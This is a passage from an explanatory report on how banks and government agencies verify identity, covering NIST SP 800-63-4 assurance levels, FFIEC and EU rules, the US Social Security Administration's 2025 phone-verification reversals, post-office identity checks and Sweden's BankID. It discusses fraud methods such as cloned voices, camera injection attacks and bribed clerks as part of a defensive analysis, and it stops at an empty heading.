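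The long-term replacement is ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. This advice at first surprised Schneier, because people have studied these newer algorithms for less time and AI might find flaws in them too. Valsorda is more reassured, because the AI companies have evidently been examining the mathematics behind them and he regards the result they published about it as purely theoretical.

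Post-quantum passkeys are not ready for bank customers. The security-key maker Yubico opened testing of a key with the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA on 3 November 2026, but its *PQC Beta Program* offers the key for evaluation, not production use. Owners of existing YubiKeys will have to buy new ones because their internal software cannot be updated. Mitra, Chakkaravarthy and colleagues (2026), in *ML-DSA for Web Authentication*, proposed a way to add the algorithm to the web standard, in a draft due to expire on 24 September. Thiers (2026), in *Passkeys in the post-quantum era*, argues that new algorithms are not enough, because the hardware, the secure channels and the certificates that vouch for a device must change as well. Part of the difficulty is that a common form of ML-DSA signature takes 3,309 bytes, against 64 for P-256, which is a lot for a tiny chip to handle.

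In the meantime, a bank can change which algorithms its website accepts for new passkeys. Valsorda suggests P-384 and RSA as stopgaps where ML-DSA is unavailable, though not every phone or security key supports them. Existing passkeys cannot be converted, so each customer will have to register a new one, and the natural way to authorise that is to log in with the old one. This works only while the old signatures are hard to forge. A bank that waits until forgery is easy would have to put all its passkey users through account recovery.

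## Assurance standards: the NIST guidelines of 2025 and the rules for banks

A bank that puts customers through account recovery has to decide how much evidence is enough. Standards bodies try to settle this in advance with *assurance levels*, ranked sets of checks that each aim to stop a stated range of attacks. The most detailed scheme is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), or SP 800-63-4. NIST released the final text in July 2025, after two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments, to replace the 2017 edition. In the guidelines, "SHALL" in capitals marks a requirement, "SHOULD" a recommendation and "MAY" a permission.

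NIST grades identity proofing on one scale, the identity assurance level (IAL), and authentication on another, the authentication assurance level (AAL). A bank that examines a customer's passport in a branch and then lets them log in with only a password has strong proofing but weak authentication, so an impostor will target the password.

### Three levels of proofing

Identity proofing under the guidelines has three steps. The organisation gathers enough details to identify one person, checks that the documents and details are genuine, and then checks that they belong to the applicant.

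In the proofing volume, Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025) sort evidence into three grades. A bank or phone account can count as "fair" evidence because the provider followed formal procedures to identify the holder. "Strong" evidence, such as a driving licence, carries a photograph or other biometric and comes from an issuer under regular public oversight. "Superior" evidence adds data the issuer has digitally signed, as in the chip of a modern passport, so software can detect any alteration.

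| Level | Evidence | How the applicant shows it is theirs | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One item, fair or better | For example, by returning a code sent to a validated address; a face comparison is optional | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, stolen personal data |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong item, two strong, or one superior | By a face comparison, a code posted to a validated address, or a secure login to a related account | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents and simple deception |
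| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | In an on-site session with a trained agent, who also collects a biometric | Also advanced forgery and deception, and later denials by the applicant |

IAL2 and IAL3 require the same documents, but an applicant can reach only IAL2 from home. This is because an impostor at home controls the camera and can replace its picture with AI-generated video, which security engineers call an *injection attack*. Temoshok and colleagues consider every form of remote proofing vulnerable to this in some way. They require organisations to look for software that imitates a camera and to analyse the images for signs of forgery. In video interviews, staff must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that these measures will not catch every attack.

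At IAL3 the organisation controls the equipment. The agent can join by video as long as the applicant is at a kiosk that the organisation controls.

NIST also sets minimum accuracy for automated checks, and some of the minimums are low. A document scanner may accept up to one forged document in ten. A remote face check must accept fewer than 7% of impostors who present a fake face. A product that only just met both limits would let through about 0.7% of impostors who used both a forged document and a fake face, if its errors were independent. If each success were worth $2,000, an attempt would bring in $14 on average, much more than an automated attempt is likely to cost.

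Good products may do far better than the minimum. The applicant's details must also match official records, but stolen data can pass that check, so much depends on other defences, such as detecting that one device has submitted many applications or that a phone number has just moved to a new SIM. NIST recommends these two checks but does not require them.

### The rules on personal facts and voices

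Temoshok and colleagues write that knowledge questions "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification" at any level. They still allow an organisation to use the questions in its fraud management, for example by looking more closely at an applicant who gives a wrong answer.

The same volume requires organisations to prevent failed applicants from working out which of their details were correct, because criminals use refusals to find errors in stolen data. A call-centre agent gives away this information by telling a caller that the address matches but the date of birth does not.

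For authentication, NIST states that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used". Faces and fingerprints are acceptable, but only together with a physical authenticator, such as the phone that holds a passkey. A biometric system must also have a false match rate of no more than one in 10,000. The verifier that accepted so many cloned voices in Hong and colleagues' Mandarin experiment would have met that limit, so the guidelines exclude such a system only because they separately ban voice.

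The two volumes are not fully consistent, because the proofing volume still lists voiceprints among the biometrics that an organisation may compare with an applicant's identity evidence or official records. This probably has little practical effect, since ordinary passports and driving licences contain no voiceprint. But a bank that repeats proofing for a customer who has lost their phone might take the list as permission to use the voiceprint it has on file. The bank would then have to keep the success rate of fakes below 7%. In the Mandarin experiment, fakes from even the least successful cloning tool passed at six times that rate, though the verifier had no detector of synthetic speech.

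### Three levels of authentication

| Level | What the user must show | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor, for example a password of at least 15 characters | Guessing and the use of common passwords |
| AAL2 | Two different factors; the organisation must also offer a phishing-resistant option | Also attackers who have only a stolen password |
| AAL3 | Two factors, including a private key that cannot leave protected hardware, in a phishing-resistant login | Also fake websites, copied keys and theft of the secrets an organisation stores |

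An ordinary bank call rates poorly on this scale. For example, a caller might give a date of birth and a memorable word, pass a voice check and read back a texted code.

Under the NIST guidelines, knowing a customer's date of birth does not count as authentication. NIST dropped security questions as a means of authentication in 2017. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that the answers are often "private but not secret". Organisations also have to store them in readable form, because people give approximate answers such as "Central High" for "Central High School".

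The memorable word is a kind of password, but NIST's rules for passwords do not suit phone calls. A password used with another factor must have at least eight characters and travel over an encrypted connection that lets the customer's device confirm it has reached the real organisation. Customers who speak the word to an agent get no such confirmation. The organisation must also request the whole password, which rules out the common practice of asking for only some of its letters, such as the third and fifth.

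NIST bans the voice check, which leaves only the texted code, still accepted as one factor. The four checks may feel thorough to the customer, but together they reach Authentication Assurance Level 1 (AAL1), the lowest level, at best.

A bank can authenticate callers more strongly through its app on their phones. If the customer unlocks the app with a PIN and types in a number the agent reads out, the bank has evidence of two factors, which is enough for AAL2, though the method is not phishing-resistant. If the customer starts the call inside the app, the bank can rely on their passkey login.

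NIST also treats a change to the registered phone number as the addition of a new authenticator. A bank that followed the guidelines could not let agents change the number as routinely as they correct an address. This would close one of the easiest routes to a reset.

### Are phone callers covered?

NIST's position on call centres changed during drafting. In a web copy of the first draft, NIST (2023) described checking the identities of callers to customer support services or call centres as "out of scope for this document". The Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board (FRTIB), which runs a savings plan for US federal employees, replied that it often dealt with such calls and would like guidance on them, and that the callers were often unable to authenticate any other way. Neustar, which had a commercial interest in caller authentication, had already told NIST that knowledge questions in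 government call centres were a major vulnerability.

NIST had dropped the exclusion by the second draft, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024), and it does not appear in the final preface. But NIST did not add any rules for callers. The final guidelines apply to "all online services", and the main volume mentions call centres only among "other mechanisms for identity management" that an organisation should consider alongside its online ones. The guidelines therefore neither expressly include nor exclude phone callers.

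The proofing volume (Temoshok et al.) allows four types of identity proofing: automated or attended, each either remote or on-site. Remote attended proofing uses a secure video session in which the applicant stays in view throughout. A voice-only call with an agent fits none of the four types, so a bank cannot use one to reach even IAL1.

The agent could instead text the caller a link and have them photograph a passport and their own face during the call. This can count as remote proofing, although an accomplice on another line could persuade the real customer to take the photographs.

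Later guidance has focused on applying the existing rules. Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4* reported in July 2026 that a working group had written a manual for agencies moving to the new edition, and that the manual added no requirements.

The guidelines bind US federal agencies, except for their national security systems. They are voluntary for banks and other private organisations, so a bank that relies on voiceprints is not breaking any NIST rule it must follow.

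### What American bank regulators say about calls

In 2021 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank regulators coordinate their supervision, issued *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*. One section covers criminals who deceive call-centre and help-desk staff into resetting passwords. It advises banks to assess that risk, train their staff and use stronger checks for resets.

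An appendix to the FFIEC guidance gives examples of stronger checks for account recovery: a one-time code sent to a device already on file, an authenticator app, a video chat, a call back to a known number, and "biometric voice recognition". Account recovery is where an impostor with a cloned voice has most to gain. Four years later, NIST banned voice recognition for authentication.

The two bodies also differ on knowledge questions. FFIEC says that reliable ways of verifying identity "generally do not depend solely on knowledge-based questions". This wording allows a bank to combine the questions with something else, whereas NIST does not count a correct answer as evidence of identity. A bank that added a voice check to its questions would be using two factors from the FFIEC list, but NIST would accept neither.

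Some of the FFIEC advice is less dated. It recommends stronger checks before a customer changes an address, password or registered device, limits on the size and number of payments, and special procedures for lost phones and changed numbers. It also suggests that banks watch for customers who contact them in an unusual way or from an unusual place.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an FFIEC member, still has the 2021 version on its website, with voice recognition among the listed controls. The FFIEC warned in the appendix that the effectiveness of these controls might change, so a bank does not need to wait for a revision before dropping one.

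The guidance also does not require banks to adopt any of them, because FFIEC states that it imposes no new regulatory requirements. Banks do have binding duties under other rules, such as verifying a customer's identity when opening an account and protecting customer information, and the practices the guidance describes can help them meet those duties.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union has gone further and made authentication rules compulsory for banks and other payment firms. Its second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires *strong customer authentication* when someone opens their account online or starts an electronic payment. The customer must supply two independent factors, one of which may be a physical trait, which the directive calls "inherence". For a remote payment, the approval must also be tied to the amount and the recipient, much like the transaction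 signing described earlier. Detailed rules have applied since September 2019, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

The European rules are stricter than the American guidance about when a bank must authenticate a customer, but looser than the NIST guidelines about which methods it may use. In a 2019 opinion, the European Banking Authority accepted challenge questions as a knowledge element and voice recognition as an inherence element. A bank can therefore satisfy a binding European rule with two methods that NIST rejects.

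The directive also gives less protection to phone calls. According to its preamble, telephone payment orders do not need as much protection as online payments. But the directive covers any action through a remote channel that may carry a risk of payment fraud, which could be read to include changing a phone number during a call.

Britain's main guidance on identity proofing is the government's Good Practice Guide 45. An organisation scores five things: how strong the evidence is, whether it is genuine, whether the identity has been active over time, how likely the identity is to be fraudulent, and whether it belongs to the person presenting it. The combination of scores gives low, medium, high or very high confidence in the identity. Unlike the NIST guidelines, the guide has given some credit for well-designed knowledge questions. It applies to companies that seek certification under the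 government's digital identity scheme. Banks are subject to the money-laundering regulations, which require them to verify a customer's identity from a reliable and independent source but not to use the guide's scores.

### Do strict standards shut people out?

The usual objection to stricter proofing is that it stops honest people from getting services, and NIST's own accuracy limits partly support this. A compliant document scanner may reject up to one genuine document in ten, and a compliant face comparison one genuine face in 100. A product that only just met both limits would reject about 11% of honest applicants on their first attempt. Many would pass on a second, but people with worn documents or poor cameras would probably fail again.

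Error rates may also be higher than average for some demographic groups. For face comparison, NIST allows a group's error rate to be at most 25% worse than the overall rate.

NIST's main remedy is the *trusted referee*, a trained person who can make a judgement when the standard process fails. A referee might accept a marriage certificate to explain why two documents show different surnames. Temoshok and colleagues expect referees to help many groups, including people without the usual documents, disabled and older people, homeless people, victims of identity theft and people displaced by disasters. An applicant may also bring a *reference*, such as a caseworker, to vouch for them. The reference must pass proofing at the same level or higher, which makes it harder for a criminal to invent one.

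This answers part of the objection. But at IAL1 and IAL2 NIST only recommends that organisations provide referees, so they can comply without offering any. At IAL3 it makes no such recommendation. Referees also work on-site or by video, so someone who has only a landline cannot reach one from home.

Referees add staff costs and face a higher proportion of fraud than the automated process does. Suppose a million people apply, 1% of them impostors, and the automated process rejects 11% of the honest applicants and 90% of the impostors. If everyone it rejects goes on to a referee, the referees will see 108,900 honest people and 9,000 impostors. Nearly 8% of their cases will be fraudulent, compared with 1% of the original applications. At 20 minutes a session, they will need about 39,000 hours, or 25 full-time staff for a year.

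Impostors who reach a referee will look for a sympathetic person to make an exception. NIST therefore requires organisations to train referees to detect forged documents, compare faces and recognise signs that someone is coaching or pressuring the applicant. Organisations must also record the reason for each referee session and the decision made, and guard against staff who collude with criminals.

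An organisation can also reduce exclusion by splitting a service, as NIST suggests, so that people can use its less sensitive functions, such as blocking a lost card, at a lower assurance level.

For customers who cannot use a face check, NIST accepts a code sent by post to an address the organisation has confirmed with an authoritative source. The postal delay slows criminals who attack many accounts at once, but a relative in the same house can open the envelope. The customer must still have an identity document examined, which means going somewhere in person if they have no camera.

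## Checking identity in person: the US Social Security Administration and the post office

A clerk at a counter can compare an identity document with the person who presents it. A cloned voice doesn't help an impostor there, and software that makes 40 calls at once cannot appear in person. Sending callers to a counter therefore looks like a simple answer to cheap impersonation, provided people can get to one and the staff can handle the extra visits. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement, survivors' and disability benefits, announced such a plan in March 2025 and abandoned most of it within a month.

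### The plan to send callers to offices

Until spring 2025, staff on the SSA's national phone line could change the bank account that received a person's benefits if the caller confirmed details in the agency's records. Anyone who knew those details could redirect the next payment. On 12 March, in *Correcting the Record about Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services*, the SSA said that about 40% of this fraud involved a phone call, and that beneficiaries would now have to change their bank details online or at an office.

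Six days later the agency extended the rule to new claims. Under *Social Security Strengthens Identity Proofing Requirements and Expedites Direct Deposit Changes* (2025), people could begin a claim by phone but had to prove their identity, through an online account or in person, before completing it. The rule was to start on 31 March. The agency also promised to process new bank details within one business day. It had previously held online changes for 30 days, which gave beneficiaries time to notice a change they had not made.

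A senior SSA official estimated in an internal memo that the plan would send 75,000 to 85,000 more people to offices each week (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Proposed Trump policy could force thousands of citizens applying for Social Security*). The agency had about 1,200 offices, so each would have received 13 or 14 extra visitors per working day. That is a modest addition to the daily average of about 100 implied by the 31 million visits in fiscal year 2025 (Nextgov/FCW, 2025, *Social Security wants about 15 million fewer visits in its field offices*). But the government also planned to cut 7,000 of the agency's 57,000 jobs. If the cuts had fallen evenly, each remaining employee would have had nearly 30% more visitors. Some customers already waited months for an appointment, and an advocacy group expected more than 40 offices to close.

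Distance was the other main objection. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group that opposed the plan, calculated in *Restricting Phone Services for Social Security Will Harm Seniors* that 6 million people aged 65 and over lived more than a 45-mile round trip from their nearest office. It measured in straight lines, so real journeys are longer. Over 6 million older people do not drive, and nearly 8 million have a condition that makes travel difficult. These groups overlap, but many of the people in them are the customers who rely most on the phone.

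### A month of reversals

On 26 March the SSA exempted claims for disability benefits, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little money. It explained in *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025) that staff have several other chances to check identity while deciding those claims. On 12 April the Social Security Administration (2025) allowed anyone to make the remaining claims by phone too, and only people whose claims its new screening software flagged as suspicious would have to visit an office.

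Bank details followed a separate course, and the agency's public statements and staff instructions did not always agree.

| Date | New claims by phone | Changes to bank details by phone |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2025 | To end on 31 March | To end |
| 26 March | To end for retirement, survivors' and family claims on 14 April | To end on 14 April |
| 12 April | Allowed, unless the software flags the claim | Still to end |
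| 28 April | Allowed | Allowed with a PIN from an online account |
| Late July | Allowed | PIN optional, according to a regulatory filing |
| August | Allowed | PIN still compulsory, according to staff instructions |

In July the SSA also planned to ask for the PIN when people phoned for routine help, such as getting a tax form. The agency estimated that this would send 3.4 million more people to its offices, according to Axios' *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional* (2025). It dropped the plan after protests. It told regulators that the PIN had become optional for bank details as well, but Government Executive's *SSA said it removed strict ID requirements on its phone line* (2025) described internal instructions that still required it.

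The SSA stated in a March notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), that since at least July 2025 its stricter checks had applied only to changes of bank details. For most other requests, callers can still identify themselves by answering knowledge questions, according to AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans.

### What the fraud figures supported

The 40% figure means that about 40 of every 100 known thefts committed by changing bank details involved a call. It does not measure how many calls were attempts at theft.

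The best evidence on payment theft through the SSA's phone line comes from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025). Auditors searched records from October to December 2023 for cases in which phone staff changed a beneficiary's bank details, the beneficiary reported a missing payment, and the details then changed again. They found 3,109 such beneficiaries and examined 200 at random. Thieves had diverted payments from 82 of them. Extrapolating from the sample gives about 1,197 people and $2.2 million over the three months, or about $1,850 each. By April 2025 the agency had recovered about a tenth of the money, and 19 of the 82 had not received a replacement payment.

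The audit also allows a rough estimate of how rare these thefts were. Phone staff changed bank details for 74,916 people in 30 days of October 2024. At that pace they would handle about 225,000 changes in three months, so roughly one in 190 was a theft. This estimate combines figures from different years and misses unreported thefts. Annual losses of about $9 million were also tiny compared with the agency's benefit payments, which averaged over $1 trillion a year between 2015 and 2022.

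The auditors listened to 225 calls from October 2024 to see how well the phone checks worked. Staff had not verified the caller properly in 77 of them (34%). None of the 77 changes turned out to be a theft, but that is weak reassurance, because if one change in 190 is fraudulent, a sample of 77 would contain no thefts about two times in three.

In one case the auditors describe, someone redirected a man's $1,343 retirement payment by phone in October 2023. The agency replaced the money and put a fraud block on his record, under which staff are supposed to make further changes only at an office. But in May 2024 someone changed his bank details again, and he missed another payment. In another case, a thief changed a woman's bank details and address in the same call, so the notice that should have warned her went to North Carolina instead of Nebraska.

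The SSA expected its software to flag 70,000 of the 4.5 million new claims it took by phone each year (The Signal, *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing*, 2025). In the first weeks it screened more than 110,000 claims and rated two as highly likely to be fraudulent (Nextgov/FCW, *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*, 2025). The three-day hold for screening had slowed retirement claims by 25%, and the agency removed it.

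If two in every 110,000 phone claims were likely frauds, a year's claims would include about 80. Even the reduced plan, which would have sent 70,000 people to an office, would have required more than 850 visits for each likely fraud. The software may have missed skilled impostors, whose claims would look ordinary. Still, an internal document quoted by Fortune (2025) recorded no significant fraud among the flagged cases.

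The agency made a stronger claim for its checks on bank details, which flagged over 20,000 Social Security numbers between 29 March and 26 April. Up to 72% of those flagged did not resubmit the request, which a spokesperson took as a sign that many were fraudsters. The spokesperson put the savings at $19.9 million. That is about $1,380 for each request that was not resubmitted, close to one month's benefit in the auditors' examples, so the agency seems to have counted almost everyone who gave up as a fraudster.

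The SSA's later figures make that unlikely. For its March 2026 notice, the agency estimated what happens each year to people who ask to change their bank details.

| What the person does | People a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the details by phone with a PIN | 528,626 | 20% |
| Tries a PIN by phone and fails | 26,343 | 1% |
| Visits an office without identity documents and uses a PIN there | 395 | under 0.1% |
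| Drops out of the PIN process and uses another method | 2,084,532 | 79% |

The agency assumes that these 2 million people are honest customers who change their details some other way. If four in five honest callers abandon the check, a caller who abandons it is probably honest.

### How the phone PIN works

The PIN links a phone call to an identity check that the customer completed earlier. To open an online account, the customer uploads a photograph of an identity document and a selfie to Login.gov or ID.me. When the customer rings to change bank details, an automated system puts them in a queue for a callback. A member of staff phones and directs them to a web page, where they log in, generate the eight-digit PIN and read it out.

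This is much better than asking for a date of birth and an address, but a customer can still give the PIN to the wrong person. The PIN lasts three hours, while NIST allows ten minutes for a texted code. An impostor can ring a beneficiary, claim to be Social Security returning their call and ask for the PIN, as genuine staff do. The callback adds little protection, because callers can choose the phone number it goes to. In its public guidance, *What to Know about Proving Your Identity* (2025), the agency told people to ignore text messages about proving their identity, but the 2026 notice lets staff text them the link to the PIN page.

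Customers without an SSA account can ask their bank to send the SSA the new details, or go to an office. Managers can also approve an exception for someone in severe hardship, who then answers the old knowledge questions. But an impostor who has opened a bank account in a victim's name may be able to use the bank route, and one with a convincing story of illness might get the exception.

The alternatives matter more now that the government has moved away from paper cheques, which leaves beneficiaries dependent on a bank account or a prepaid card. Biometric Update's *Social Security Admin eases phone ID verification rules, but confusion persists* gave 30 September 2025 as the end date for the cheques. Offices are also harder to reach. The SSA set a target of no more than 15 million visits in the 2026 fiscal year, half the previous total, and Senator Warren's office published a *Letter to SSA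 re Reported Field Office Closures* in July 2026.

### Login.gov's checks at the post office

The United States already has a much denser network of counters in its post offices. In 2022 the US Postal Service (USPS) began a pilot to check documents for Login.gov users who could not prove their identity online, and it later extended the pilot nationally, according to USPS. By September 2025 more than 18,000 post offices offered the check, and 99% of the public lived within ten miles of one, according to Login.gov's handbook page *USPS IPP-B Spot Checks*.

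The customer has to start online. Login.gov's *Verify your identity in person* sets out the steps:

1. On the website, the customer enters details from a state-issued identity card, a Social Security number and a phone number.
2. Login.gov emails a barcode and a deadline for the visit.
3. The customer takes the barcode and the same card to a post office. It must be an unexpired driving licence or other state identity card, and clerks cannot accept a passport or military card.
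4. A clerk scans the barcode and examines the card. The visit is free and needs no appointment.
5. Login.gov emails the result within 24 hours. The clerk never learns it.

A customer who fails can try again, online or in person. But the process excludes many of the people who could not get a phone PIN, because it requires having an email address and using a website. Someone whose only document is a passport has to find another way, even though a passport is harder to forge than most state cards. The visit also does not meet NIST's highest proofing level, IAL3, which requires a trained agent to collect a biometric.

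Login.gov does little quality control at post offices. Each month up to two of its employees volunteer to go through the process and report whether the clerk compared the card with their face and checked its expiry date. At two visits a month, reaching every office once would take 750 years. Login.gov's online checks have had problems too. According to GAO, the inspector general of the General Services Administration reported in 2023 that Login.gov did not fully meet NIST's guidelines.

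Few people use the post office check. The Postal Service carried out just over 750,000 identity checks for federal agencies in the 2025 fiscal year, including fingerprinting for the FBI and checks for unemployment insurance, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Expanding Access to Government Services Through the Postal Network* (2026). Even if every one had been for Login.gov, the average office would have seen fewer than one customer a week. Clerks who do the check that rarely are unlikely to become good at it, and Login.gov advises customers to ask for a supervisor if the clerk does not know how to proceed.

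### Postident and the British Post Office

Germany's Deutsche Post sells a similar service to banks. Under Postident, which dates from the 1990s, a bank gives a new customer a form or a code to take to a post office. The clerk compares the customer with their identity card or passport, records the document's details and has the customer sign. Deutsche Post sends the result to the bank, which uses it to meet its duties under the money-laundering law. Customers can also identify themselves by video call or with the electronic function of their identity card. The in-person check works well partly because German adults must own an identity card or a passport, so almost everyone has a document that clerks know how to examine.

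Britain's Post Office checks people for GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service. As in the American scheme, applicants enter their details online and take a barcode to the counter. The British clerk scans the document and also photographs the applicant, so someone can examine the picture later if the check proves wrong. The service accepts passports as well as driving licences.

The US Postal Service probably could not sell American banks an identity-checking service like Postident. In 2006 Congress barred it from starting new commercial services unrelated to mail. A 2022 law let it work for state, local and tribal governments, but only for non-commercial purposes. To check customers in person, banks would have to use their own branches or get the law changed.

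Branches are the obvious place for a bank to check its customers' identity, because staff there can see the account, issue cards and refuse suspicious requests. Customers of app-only banks have no branch to visit, and others are losing theirs. The consumer group Which? has counted more than 6,000 branch closures in Britain since 2015. Major banks there now share "banking hubs", where the Post Office runs a counter for everyday transactions and staff from each bank attend on set days. Customers could also prove their identity at a hub, though someone who has just lost their phone might have to wait several days for their own bank's staff to be there.

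### Could everyone visit once?

The United States has about 260 million adults. If each visited one of the 18,000 post offices within a year, and the offices opened 300 days, the load would be

260,000,000 / (18,000 × 300) ≈ 48 visits per office per day.

If each visit took ten minutes, every post office would need about eight hours of extra work a day, or one more full-time clerk. The SSA could not do the job alone, because each of its 1,200 offices would have to see nearly 870 people a day, more than eight times as many as now. Spreading the visits over five years would cut each post office's load to about ten visits a day, which would take 100 minutes.

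The Postal Service already runs a large counter service of this kind for passport applications. It earns $35 per application, and these fees bring in about 80% of its $387 million in revenue from government services. That implies nearly nine million applications a year, or about six a day at each of the roughly 4,850 offices that accept them. Checking every adult over five years would require about six times as many visits a year, spread over nearly four times as many offices.

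In the same accounts, identity checks brought in less than 4% of the $387 million, or under $21 each on average. The law requires the Postal Service to set prices that cover the cost of such work. Checking every adult once at $21 would cost about $5.4 billion, or roughly a quarter of the losses reported to the FBI for 2025 alone. But checking identity in person would not have prevented most of those losses, such as those from investment scams in which victims sent the money themselves.

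Visitor numbers might also differ widely from the average, from several hundred a day at a city post office to one or two in a village. Government Executive (2026) reported that only about 1,250 post offices take fingerprints, and that 30.4 million people, or 9% of the population, live more than an hour from one. A scheme that collected biometrics would have to equip thousands more offices or require long journeys like those the SSA's critics objected to.

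A bank has a much smaller problem if it sends customers to a counter only when they have lost every other means of authentication. In the earlier example, a bank with a million customers still had 12,000 genuine resets a year after synced passkeys had handled the rest. With 50 branches open 250 days a year, that is about one visit per branch per day.

### What a visit costs an impostor

A visit changes the economics of fraud because every attempt uses up somebody's time and puts that person at risk. The earlier inequality needs another term:

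*p* × *G* > *c* + *q* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *c* the cost of the attempt, *q* the chance of arrest, and *L* the payment someone would need to accept being arrested. Suppose a forged card, travel and a hired impostor's fee cost $300, the chance of arrest is 2%, and *L* is $20,000. The right-hand side is then $700. For a gain of $2,000, such attempts are profitable only if more than 35% succeed. An automated call for the same gain needed a success rate of about 0.05%.

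These figures are invented, but the comparison holds even if they change a lot. If the gain is $50,000, however, the break-even rate falls to 1.4%, so a visit protects ordinary accounts much better than high-value ones.

Clerks make enough mistakes that hiring an impostor can be profitable. In a 2014 experiment by David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers who compared photographs with the people in front of them wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs, and were no more accurate than students. At that rate, the hired impostor in the example, who costs $700, would bring in an average of $280 on a $2,000 account and $7,000 on a $50,000 one.

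A better forged card passes the comparison of faces because it carries the victim's name and the impostor's own photograph. Software that checks the typed details against official records will not detect this. Reading the signed chip in a passport would expose the swap, but American driving licences generally have no such chip.

A corrupt clerk is more dangerous than a careless one. Bribery raises *p* almost to 1 and removes most of the impostor's risk of arrest, and the same clerk can approve many impostors. Criminals bribed support staff at Coinbase for customer data, and a post office network has far more staff whom criminals could approach. An organisation can limit the damage by recording which clerk approved each person, looking for clerks who approve unusual numbers of people, and alerting customers through their old contact details.

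Criminals can also trick a genuine person into passing the check for them. German consumer advice centres have warned of fake employers who tell job applicants to complete Postident or its video equivalent as part of their application. The applicant presents a genuine card, the clerk checks it correctly, and the criminals gain control of a bank account in the applicant's name. A clerk might prevent this by saying what the check is for and asking whether the customer expects to open an account.

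### What the customer takes home

If a customer shows a passport at a branch on Monday and phones the bank on Tuesday, the bank has good evidence of who visited but nothing that connects the visitor to the voice on the phone. The agent has to fall back on the questions or codes the bank already used, so an impostor who calls faces the same check as before the visit.

The SSA's rules leave a gap because an identity check at an office protects only one transaction. Customers must prove their identity again at their next visit if the agency requires proof then. Customers who prove their identity online get an account they can keep using, which can also produce a PIN for later calls.

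A visit therefore protects later calls only if the clerk gives the customer a credential they can use to authenticate from then on. At a bank, that could mean registering a passkey on the customer's phone at the counter, so that they can start later calls from the app. A customer without a smartphone could get a card reader and a PIN, and every customer could get printed recovery codes. Someone who rings the bank four times a year would then need one visit for 40 calls over a decade.

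A bank that has issued credentials in person also has to replace them by an equally strong method, such as a second visit or another credential the customer registered earlier. Otherwise an impostor can avoid the in-person check by asking the call centre for a reset.

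## Sweden's BankID and the European Union's identity wallet

Swedish banks already give nearly every customer BankID, an electronic identity (eID) that the banks developed together. Customers can use it to prove who they are to any connected company or authority, on a website or during a phone call. Few countries have tried replacing security questions with a key on the customer's phone on this scale, and Swedish fraudsters have had years to look for ways round it.

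### One key for thousands of organisations

Finansiell ID-Teknik, a company owned by banks, runs BankID, and individual banks issue the credentials, according to BankID's issuer declaration. An applicant needs a Swedish personal identity number and an account at an issuing bank, which must have checked their identity. Most people keep their BankID in a phone app and unlock it with a code of at least six digits, a fingerprint or their face. The app then signs the request, much as a phone signs a passkey login. Unlike a passkey, which works only at the site it was created for, one BankID works at every service that accepts it, so customers have to check for themselves which organisation's name the app shows.

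More than 8.7 million people have a BankID, and about 7,500 services accept it, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden to launch government eID in December 2026*. In Biometric Update's *Can BankID spread its footprint outside of the Nordics?*, a BankID executive said it covers 99.7% of Swedish adults. BankID's statistics show 4.1 billion identifications and signatures in 2019. The number had reached 7.9 billion by 2025, or about two and a half per user per day, according to Realtid's *Fiasko hotar statens utmanare till Bank-id* (2026).

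The same credential opens accounts at every bank, so it is only as safe as the least careful issuer. A bank may issue a new BankID remotely to a customer who logs in with an older tool, such as a code-generating device. An impostor who persuades a customer to read out codes from that device may therefore be able to get a BankID in the customer's name on the impostor's own phone. Most internet banks show customers all their BankIDs, including those issued by other banks, but customers have to check for themselves. The app also keeps a history of up to four years.

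### Identifying a caller, step by step

BankID has a separate function for phone calls. BankID's */phone/auth*, a page for developers, and the company's guide for businesses describe how it works:

1. The bank's system sends BankID the customer's 12-digit personal number and states whether the customer or the bank started the call. It can add a text for the customer to read, of up to about 1,100 characters.
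2. BankID returns a reference number, which the bank's system uses to ask whether the customer has responded.
3. The customer opens the app, which asks who made the call.
4. The app shows the name of the organisation and any text the bank has added. The customer enters their code or uses a fingerprint or face.
5. The bank receives confirmation and the agent carries on with the call.

The confirmation includes the user's details, the device's IP address, the date the bank issued the BankID, and a signature, according to a software library on pkg.go.dev. The issue date is particularly useful because a day-old BankID is a warning sign when a caller wants to make a large transfer.

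The same function can collect a signature, for example on a new contract. For sensitive requests, BankID lets companies require the customer to scan a passport or national identity card during the call. An impostor who obtained a new BankID by deceit but doesn't have the customer's identity document would fail that check.

The question about who called targets the two-caller scheme, in which an accomplice posing as the bank coaches the customer. Since November 2023, a customer whose answer does not match the bank's record has seen a "Risk of fraud" warning and can then cancel or choose again, according to *Security check when using the direct identification flow in Swedish BankID* by Assently, which sells identification software. The accomplice can therefore tell the customer to pick the other answer.

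Criminals can also make the answers match by sending a text message that asks the customer to ring a fake hotline, as scammers did in Singapore. The customer then truthfully says that they made the call, which matches the bank's record. Their best remaining protection is the wording that the bank adds to the approval prompt. BankID suggests including the agent's name and title and, if the company made the call, the number it is calling from. A description of the request would help more, as it would in other approval prompts.

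A cloned voice is no use against any of these steps, but cheap automated calls still help the accomplice.

### How fraudsters adapted

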